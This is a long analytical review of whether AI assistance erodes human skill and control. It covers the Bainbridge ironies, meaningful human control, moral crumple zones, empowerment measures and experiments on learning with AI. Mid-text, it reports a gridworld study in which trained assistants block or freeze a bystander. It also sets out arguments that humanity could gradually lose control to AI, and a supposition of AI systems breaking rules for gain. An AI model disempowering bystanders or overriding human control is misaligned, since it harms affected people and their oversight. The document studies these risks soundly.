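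Accidents show the same difference between awareness and skill. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not know it was failing. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing, but they could evidently still fly it.

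Both pilots of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, were highly experienced, according to Endsley in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*. They entered the letter R into the flight computer, meaning a beacon called Rozo, but the computer selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft away from Cali. They took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes working out what had happened while the aircraft kept descending. They turned back toward Cali and hit a mountain.

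A person can lose awareness of what a system is doing within minutes and can often recover it nearly as fast, while a skill takes much longer to lose and usually longer to regain. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a loan officer who returns from a two-week holiday can read accounts as well as ever, but she may not know that the AI tool has started refusing loans to twice as many restaurants. She can catch up by spending a morning with the figures.

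These experiments are good evidence that someone who has been watching a machine may be slow to take back control from it. But they mostly show this in people whose skills were intact, so they are weaker support than they first appear for the view that control depends on skill.

### Moral judgment as a skill

On the first view, the officer can stop assessing loans as long as she still makes the value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable and whether an old bankruptcy should count against someone. This assumes that she can still make those judgments well once she no longer assesses loans herself.

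Vallor (2014), a philosopher of technology, gives a reason to doubt that. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* treats moral judgment as a skill that people have to cultivate. In Tech Ethics Lab's *Dr. Shannon Vallor Explains ‘Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures’ on Lab Podcast*, Vallor describes a tradition in which people's actions and habits shape their moral character, and notes that new technologies change people's habits. If a technology removes the occasions when people used to exercise moral judgment, they may become worse at it.

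Vallor compares this with how machines affected the skills of machinists and artisans in the twentieth century. Their practical knowledge lost much of its economic value, while engineers and office workers developed new skills. Vallor thinks information technology could likewise weaken moral skills or help people regain and improve them, but thinks market and cultural forces do not currently favour the better outcome. Vallor's examples come from automated weapons, new media and social robots. A soldier whose weapon selects its own targets, for instance, would have fewer occasions to judge whether to fire.

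Green applies the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, and expects people who delegate decisions to AI to become worse at making moral decisions unless they make an effort not to. The philosopher Charles Ess extends the worry to politics. He argues that AI systems are removing the opportunities people need to acquire and practise virtues, including those that citizens need to take part in democracy.

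If these writers are right, the officer who stops reading files loses her sense of what bankruptcies are like and also gets out of practice at deciding how much they should count, which she still has to do when she sets the rule.

Vallor presents this as a hypothesis and supports it with examples. It would be hard to test, since the bank has no record of when the officer should have shown mercy. The comparison with machinists is also imperfect, because a machinist without a lathe gets no practice, while the officer still makes moral decisions all day about her children, colleagues and neighbours. She is unlikely to lose her moral judgment in general, but she could more easily lose her judgment about debtors, which the bank relies on.

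### Does a supervisor need to be able to do the work?

One objection is that supervising is a different skill from doing. An editor can improve a novel she couldn't have written. Checking work is also often easier than doing it. Someone who can't cut a key can still tell when it doesn't turn in the lock.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* supports a version of this view. It argues that people with good character and well-trained judgment can responsibly use systems they do not fully understand, provided they know a certain minimum about what the systems do. In one of its examples, a security system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human looks at the video, sees that there is no weapon, and keeps the mistake from being acted on, without needing to know why the system made it.

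Kaber and Endsley agree that supervising and doing are different, but they see the difference as a problem. A supervisor watches the computer and agrees or disagrees with it, while someone in direct control plans, chooses and acts. The supervisor therefore gets little practice at direct control, but has to take it when the automation fails.

An editor never has to take over in an emergency. If a novelist walks out halfway through, the publisher can cancel the book. An aircraft in flight can't stop while somebody works out what to do, and neither can some industrial processes. A bank is more like a publisher, since it could stop lending for a week if its tool broke down. So Bainbridge's argument about taking over in an emergency applies only weakly to the loan officer, though her argument about checking still applies.

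The reply on checking starts with the fact that the editor learned to edit by working through many manuscripts line by line and seeing which changes helped. Although the editor has never written a novel, this experience meets Bainbridge's condition that knowledge grows through use and feedback. She stays in practice by judging the work in detail. The woman who looked at the security video was in practice too, because she has been telling armed people from unarmed ones, and objects from empty hands, all her life, and no tool had taken over that task.

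The officer who approves without reading gets no such practice. She could get some by assessing a sample of files each week before looking at the score, and later comparing her assessments with what happened. But then she would be doing much of the work the tool was supposed to save her. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

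People who cannot do a job can therefore sometimes check it, but they need a way to judge the work that doesn't come from the tool. They can check a key by trying it in the lock. It may take years to find out whether a loan was sound, and until then the loan officer has to rely on what she learned from reading the files. Today's officer has read files for years, but her successor may start out as a supervisor who has only heard about them in a training course.

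## The view that people can lose control while keeping their skills

A bank could respond to Bainbridge's worries by keeping its loan officers in practice. It could have new officers read files for two years and then test them each spring without the tool. On the third view, this would not be enough to keep them in control. If the bank also tells them to clear sixty applications an hour, they will keep passing the test but have almost no effect on its loans.

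People who hold this view think control depends mainly on a person's position, meaning how much time and information she has, what she can change, and whether anyone still needs her cooperation. She can lose all of that without becoming less skilled.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers developed a detailed account of this kind of control during a debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners and many governments wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. A common suggestion was to keep a person "in the loop". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that this is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may not know why it came on.

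Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In one of its examples, a man with a severe fear of open spaces sees that somebody in the street needs help. He agrees that he ought to go out but can't make himself do it, so his behaviour does not respond to reasons he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether a whole system of people and machines responds to reasons, and they set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, "tracking" and "tracing".

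Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A good record doesn't prove that it does. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A lending tool might similarly do well by relying on postcodes, and then misjudge a careful borrower who moves to a postcode it rates poorly.

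Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

Suppose the officer with the quota receives an application from a bakery whose largest customer has just closed. She would consider this a good reason to refuse, but the tool ignores it and she has no time to find it, so the bakery gets the loan. The system has stopped tracking her reasons, although she understands as well as ever what losing its largest customer means for a bakery. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, the usual difficulties for people who supervise such systems include incomplete information, too little time and options presented in a way that biases their choice. More practice at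 reading accounts would not fix any of these.

The bank may still have control, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the system to track the reasons of designers, managers or legislators instead of the operator's. If the bank's managers have decided to accept some bad loans in return for speed, and the tool lends as they intended, it tracks their reasons, and the officer has lost control of the bakery's loan to her employer.

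If tracing fails, there may be nobody in control, even if everyone involved is good at their job. The officer knows that people will hold her responsible for the loans she signs, but she has never learned what the tool leaves out. The tool's developers do know, but they assume that catching its mistakes is the officer's job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

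Supporters of the second view can fairly point out that tracing requires somebody to understand the system, which takes skill, and that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves recommend more training. But on their account, the person with that skill may not be the one who signs, and skill alone is never enough. They also recommend changing the surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars separate lanes away from cyclists. The bank could similarly send the officer only the ten hardest files a day.

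### Taking the blame

If the bakery fails, an auditor checking who approved the loan will find the officer's name. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies what happens to people in her position after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

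Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing problems for weeks and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

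In the simplest sense, the operators controlled the outcome, because it depended on their judgment. If they had left the pumps running, the accident would probably have been minor. But they had the wrong information to judge with. The case is therefore better evidence that skilled people need good information than that the operators had no effect on events.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were switched off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver, who may have been looking down, had some control because she could have braked. But Uber's engineers had made the decisions that left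 only her to prevent the crash in the last seconds.

The Air France crash of 2009, another of Elish's cases, is weaker support for the third view. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall they should have been able to correct. Elish notes that others have attributed this failure largely to deskilling, which would make the crash an example for the second view.

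Blame sometimes falls on the machine or its manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the error on their screens, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public.

Blame is therefore poor evidence of who had control. The officer's signature shows that she had the formal authority to refuse the bakery a loan. It can also make her loss of control harder to notice, because the bank can always name a person who approved the loan.

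### Empowerment as a measure of control

Philosophical conditions such as tracking are hard to put a number on. Researchers in AI and robotics have a measure called "empowerment", which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the future state of her surroundings:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A stands for her actions and S for the state some steps later. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is how much learning her actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about S. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

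Mutual information can also be written as

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the final state, and H(S | A) is what remains once he knows her actions. In a deterministic world nothing remains, because the actions settle where she ends up. Only H(S) is left, and it is largest when she is equally likely to end up in each of the states she can reach. If there are n of those, her empowerment is log₂ n.

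For example, a man in a room divided into square cells can reach any of eight cells within a few moves, so his empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. An AI assistant then pushes a heavy box out of somebody else's way, and the box blocks the man's path. He can now reach only two cells, so his empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. He has lost 2 bits of empowerment, although he can still walk and plan a route as well as before.

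Empowerment measures how much his own actions affect where he ends up, not how many places he could end up in. If the assistant instead moved him to a random cell regardless of what he did, he could still end up in any of the eight. But his empowerment would be zero, because his actions would carry no information about which cell he landed in.

Empowerment does not capture every loss of control. The officer with sixty files an hour can still press "refuse" on any of them, so each click could carry a full bit about whether the loan goes out, as it could when she had twenty minutes for each file. She no longer has time to work out which button she wants to press, but the formula has no term for that. Empowerment would fall if, for example, the bank let the tool reject most applications before they reached her. The formula also counts every state equally, so losing the way to a broom cupboard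 lowers empowerment as much as losing the way to the exit.

### When an assistant helps one person and blocks another

An AI assistant can reduce the control of people who never use it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect on bystanders. In one of its examples, a manager's AI scheduling assistant keeps booking the few meeting rooms, and the rest of the team find it harder to organise their own work. Nobody intended this, and the team's planning skills have not declined.

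They use a variant called effective empowerment, which is the information that a person's actions do carry, given how everyone behaves, rather than the most they could carry. They add it up over an episode, counting later steps for less, and call the bystander's total J. The bystander's loss is

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

The reference assistant acts at random. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

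Their theorem gives a condition under which this must happen. A "tradeoff action" increases the user's empowerment and costs the bystander at least δ. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the random one would, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does. The bystander loses overall whenever

η·δ > ε

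In an invented example, the assistant takes ten extra tradeoff actions and the bystander loses 0.2 bits from each, or 2 bits in total. If he can gain at most 1.5 bits elsewhere, he must end up worse off. This is little more than arithmetic, but it places the cause in the assistant's behavior, since a room full of boxes that could block someone does no harm if the assistant leaves them alone.

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built a simulation on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander, both simple route-planning programs, each head for a goal square. When one of them reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and helping the user reach it. The bystander's empowerment plays no part in the assistant's training.

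The experiment used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
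| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96% comes from an assistant that often froze the bystander when he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant trained to infer the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and stops them. An assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment already accounts for the bystander moving around, so it gains less from freezing him. With the two weaker kinds of assistant, the training objective made no significant difference.

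Sometimes the assistant did harm just by standing in the wrong place. One pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user did not need to go there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, although he would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

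The percentages also need care because the definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small. An assistant that slightly raised or lowered the bystander's empowerment at random would lower it in about half the layouts, so the figures near 50% are hard to interpret. The difference between 27% and 96% is more informative, because the assistants had the same abilities and differed only in what they were trained to do.

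Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to increase the empowerment of both people. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the number of goals the user reached.

The experiment strongly supports the third view in one respect, since the bystander is the same program whichever assistant is in the room, so his skill cannot have changed. But a gridworld cannot show how often real assistants reduce people's control without affecting their skills. The grids were randomly generated rather than sampled from real offices, and a room of 25 squares with boxes in it has many bottlenecks. The simulated bystander also can't complain, book the meeting room a week earlier, or ask the manager to turn the assistant off. A person who could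 do those things might regain control, or might have to spend a lot of time trying.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the third view to whole societies. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
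2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They do so deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and it needs soldiers and police who might refuse an order.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers who lose their wages have less to spend, and a strike by people nobody needs has no effect.
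4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for laws that let it replace more.
6. If all of this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes. They might stay comfortable while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, or they might struggle to get food and energy, which they call absolute disempowerment.

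None of the premises requires anyone to lose a skill. An accountant could be as skilled as ever when her firm replaces her with a cheaper AI system. People can lose skills later, once they and their employers have less reason to invest in training, as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe in their appendix.

The loan officer's quota might come from competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. If a rival bank approves loans in a minute, the officer's manager may have to choose between imposing the quota and losing customers. The manager might understand lending perfectly and dislike the quota as much as the officer does.

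Some evidence supports the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so a state with another source of income can remain answerable to its citizens. The third premise is mostly a forecast. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports that labour's share of the US economy has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through many earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to others, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all tasks.

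In 2026, many programmers moved from writing code to reviewing code that AI had written. This change does not by itself show that they lost control. A reviewer who has time to read the code and can reject it may decide more about a program than she did when she wrote it herself. But if she receives five thousand lines in the morning and her employer wants them released by two that afternoon, she is in the same position as the officer with the quota.

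Sharma and colleagues describe a stage that could come before AI replaces people outright. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work fits human values less well. Important work would then drift away from those values while people were still doing some of it.

### Could wealth, votes or resistance keep people in control?

Critics of the argument doubt that *all* people would lose control. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people who lose their wages may still own shares and other capital, and owners would receive the income from AI's work. If AI systems earned money for themselves, governments could tax it. The heads of the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose power, and would have strong reason to act on the answer. It is more likely that a small group of people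 would gain enormous power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* roughly estimates that a world where everyone loses control, even though the technical problem of aligning AI has been solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Even if this objection is right and a small group keeps control, most people would not belong to that group, and their skills would not get them into it. Fewer people would lose control, but that is no reason to think skill protects anyone.

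Supporters of the argument also doubt that ownership is so secure, since it depends on a state to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state supports everyone by taxing AI, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. A right can also remain after the power that went with it is gone. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. British kings did notice they were losing that power, however. Charles I fought a civil war over his authority and was beheaded, and James II was driven out.

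*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since a well-aligned AI might be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaced, and might give people more effective control over their situation. This resembles the first view, on which a captain who forgets how to navigate still chooses the port, but the argument depends on whether people can go on choosing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, a society could delegate nearly everything and keep control, as long as it could take decisions back.

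Voting is the obvious way to take them back. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The third premise, that governments heed voters partly because they need them, gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies similar reasoning to contracts and property rights. An AI system gains from respecting them only while trade with people is worth more to it than breaking the rules, and the gains from that trade fall to zero as it stops depending on people. If some institution forces AI to comply anyway, control depends on whoever runs the institution. This reasoning assumes AI systems that pursue their own goals and would break the rules if they gained from it, so it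 applies less to systems that do what their owners want.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the argument leaves out society's reaction. In the scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every feedback makes matters worse, and people slide toward catastrophe with little resistance. Historically, people have resisted. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union better placed to cushion job losses and China's government controlling AI more tightly, so that a single worldwide loss of control is unlikely.

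Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to be hard to organise, because companies that gain from AI will use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and because AI could help governments predict unrest and shut it down. They also think competition will push countries to rely less on people, since a state that depends on them for its defence or its economy may fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect.

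When people resist matters, because a slow change gives them time to see what is happening but reduces their bargaining power as it goes on. The screenwriters could put pressure on the studios because the studios still needed scripts. Jedlička observes that the workers AI threatens are now often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Their skill could then help them keep control for as long as others still need it.

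## Does AI assistance weaken what people can do unaided?

The loan officer whose score fell from 80 to 68 is an invented example. Researchers have studied whether this happens to real people by giving them AI tools for between ten minutes and several months, then testing them without the tools. This section considers only the results of those tests.

Most of the studies are about learners, and only a few are about experienced workers. Evidence about learners is a poor guide to deskilling, because experienced workers built their skills years ago and would lose them only by forgetting them or ceasing to apply them.

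The tests vary a lot, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, and the size of an effect is

d = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

If d is −0.2, the average person who had AI does about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of those who did not. If d is −0.7, that drops to the 24th percentile.

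### Learning by solving problems

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each class practised in one of three ways. The school places students in classes at random, so the three groups were comparable. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had OpenAI's AI model GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. The rest had a tutor built on GPT-4, which had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

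During practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, and the tutor group did about as well as them.

The percentages look large partly because the exam was hard. According to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students without AI averaged only 32 points out of 100, and the open chatbot lowered that average by 5.4 points. The standard deviation was 27.7 points, so d is about −0.2. For the hint-giving tutor, the difference was 0.4 points. A small loss from the tutor is still possible, but a loss of more than about three points is unlikely.

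The open chatbot was also right only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it each practice problem ten times. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that students learned its errors of logic, which were much more common than its errors in arithmetic. If students had learned them, they should have done worst on the exam problems that resembled the ones it most often got wrong. The researchers think students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and didn't work through the problems. If they are right, a more accurate chatbot would not have prevented the loss. Later experiments with accurate assistants have also found losses.

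The students with the open chatbot did worse in the exam but did not believe they had learned less, although Buijsman and colleagues expected people to detect a loss of competence fairly easily. The students with the tutor believed that it had improved their exam results, but it had not.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI to pick up something new at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. The effect is large (d of about −0.74), but with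 only 26 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to −1.3. The developers with AI did not finish significantly faster.

More than half of these developers had been coding for at least seven years, but all were beginners with Trio, so the result shows a failure to acquire skill rather than deskilling.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (working out why code fails) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them alone. People who supervise AI-written code need to be able to debug, so this result is important for the view that control depends on skill. It is also one of the less certain results, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question and a 14-question quiz can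 include only a few of each.

### When people give up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants worked through a series of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the problems and, at least for the fraction problems, the correct solutions. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. Other participants never had AI.

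In the reading comprehension experiment, people who had used AI got 76% of the last three problems right, compared with 89% for people who had not, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Others sometimes quote that figure for all three experiments, but the differences in the two fractions experiments were 0.45 and 0.20.

The 0.45 is probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so more of the people who struggled with fractions stayed in the AI group. In the next experiment, they tested everyone before giving anyone the AI, and the gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations (71% against 77%).

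Some of the gap may come from people giving up. Participants could skip problems, skips counted as wrong answers, and pay did not depend on correct answers. In the three experiments, people who had used AI solved 17, 6 and 13 percentage points fewer of the final problems and skipped 9, 3 and 7 points more, though the 3-point difference could be chance. If people could have solved every problem they skipped, skipping would account for about half of each gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a task should take, so working alone starts to feel like more effort than it used to.

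Adults are unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. These experiments may therefore show that people had become less willing to try, or had missed the warm-up practice that the other participants got. Liu and colleagues tested people right after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Other evidence suggests that gaps in learning can last. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui (2025) with 120 students, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan also cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI can solve, and their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. The analysis is observational, so it can't show that AI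 caused these changes.

### An experiment in which AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, for up to 35 minutes and write an essay about it. Randomly chosen students could use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. The others could use the web but not AI.

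Everyone then took a test without help. Students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The test had five questions, so the difference was about a third of a question per student. A week later, again without AI, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher on another test and wrote better essays.

The difference is most likely due to what people were trying to learn. The Turkish students and the developers were learning a skill by solving problems, so a chatbot that solves the problems takes away their practice. The Middlebury students needed to find and understand facts, and a chatbot that explains gene editing helps with both. When it did some of their writing, they spent a larger share of their time reading and searching.

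The students with AI also spent as long learning as those without it. Contractor and Reyes point out that in many other experiments, people choose how long to work, so the results depend on both how long they study and how much they learn per minute. Suppose a student learns one fact a minute and studies for 40 minutes. If AI raises her rate to 1.25 facts a minute but she stops after 24 minutes, she learns 30 facts instead of 40. Shen and Tamkin told the developers in their study to finish as quickly as they could, which is realistic at work but not a good way to learn.

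The Middlebury students also had a reason to learn, because their pay depended on how well they did. Liu and colleagues paid people the same whether or not they got anything right. No experiment has varied the task, the time and the reward separately, so nobody can say how much of the disagreement each explains.

### Does it matter how people use the tool?

In every experiment that examined how people used AI, those who used it to understand the work did better afterwards than those who used it to do the work. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted the developers into six patterns of use. Developers who handed all the coding to AI averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who kept asking AI to find and fix their errors did worst, averaging 24%. Those who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as developers without AI. Those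 who had AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood it had the highest average, 86%, but there were only two of them.

Contractor and Reyes found something similar in their students' chat logs. Students who had AI write for them handed in better essays on the day, but a week later, when they worked without AI, the advantage was gone. These students made up 9% of those who used AI, probably fewer than ten people.

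The study does not establish that asking for explanations protects people's skills, because participants chose how to use the AI. A keen student may be more likely both to ask for explanations and to do well on the test, and she might have done just as well if she had asked for answers. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the study that the comparison of patterns does not establish cause and effect.

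In the second fractions experiment, people with access to AI solved 65% of the final problems if they mainly asked it for answers, 76% if they asked for hints, and 89% if they said they had not used it. People without access solved 77%. Someone who ignores an AI assistant gets much the same practice as someone who doesn't have one, so the 12-point gap between 89% and 77% can hardly be an effect of AI. It more likely reflects the kind of people who choose not to use AI when they have it. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups before the experiment, but they tested this with only three easy problems, which most people could solve.

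Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decide what kind of help people get. Bastani and colleagues gave some classes answers and others hints, and their experiment shows that a tool's design affects what students learn. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of hints, because the tool that gave them also had the correct solutions. The type of help doesn't determine how much students think, since they can use hints lazily or check a ready-made answer carefully. Fan notes that researchers have randomly assigned people to different tools, and to having AI or not, but they didn't randomly assign who does the thinking in any of the experiments Fan reviews.

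In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Partway through, two of the three groups could give up a small part of their score to see where one object belonged, and the deduction was almost twice as large for one group as for the other. In the last stage, without help, all three groups were equally accurate. But people who had been offered help for the smaller deduction took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had help and 87 for those who had been offered it for the larger deduction.

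People in the experiment improved more if they spent more of their time working alone before asking for help, while the number of times they asked made no clear difference. This fits the idea that skill depends on who does the thinking, but again people chose how long to try before asking.

The timing of AI use may also matter. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial with about 100 law students. Some used AI from the start of a piece of legal work, and others used it only to edit at the end. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the students who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away. This suggests that trying alone first isn't always better. But every student used AI at some stage, so the trial can't show whether they would have learned more without it.

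### Do experienced workers get worse?

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that started using such a tool in late 2021. The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the tool arrived and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

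If AI caused this drop, it matters a great deal, because doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. The HMP Global Learning Network reports a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

Other doctors soon questioned the result, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* collects their criticisms. Only 19 doctors took part, so a few performing unusually badly that winter could have lowered the average. The patients before and after also differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and such differences can matter more than the AI. In the study's data, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, while the odds after AI arrived were 0.69 times the odds before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust for unmeasured differences.

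The study also did not report withdrawal times, which are how long the doctors spent looking as they drew the camera back out. Doctors who hurry see less, so if the centres were busier after the tool arrived, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. Two other measures, the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, though one would expect them to if the doctors had become worse at seeing adenomas.

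A real drop could still have a cause other than lost skill. A doctor used to a tool that marks suspicious spots might look less carefully when it is off, and might be back to normal after a morning without it. Budzyń and colleagues describe their result as a possible effect on doctors' behaviour. Some colonoscopy research also suggests that skills are not lost. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal.

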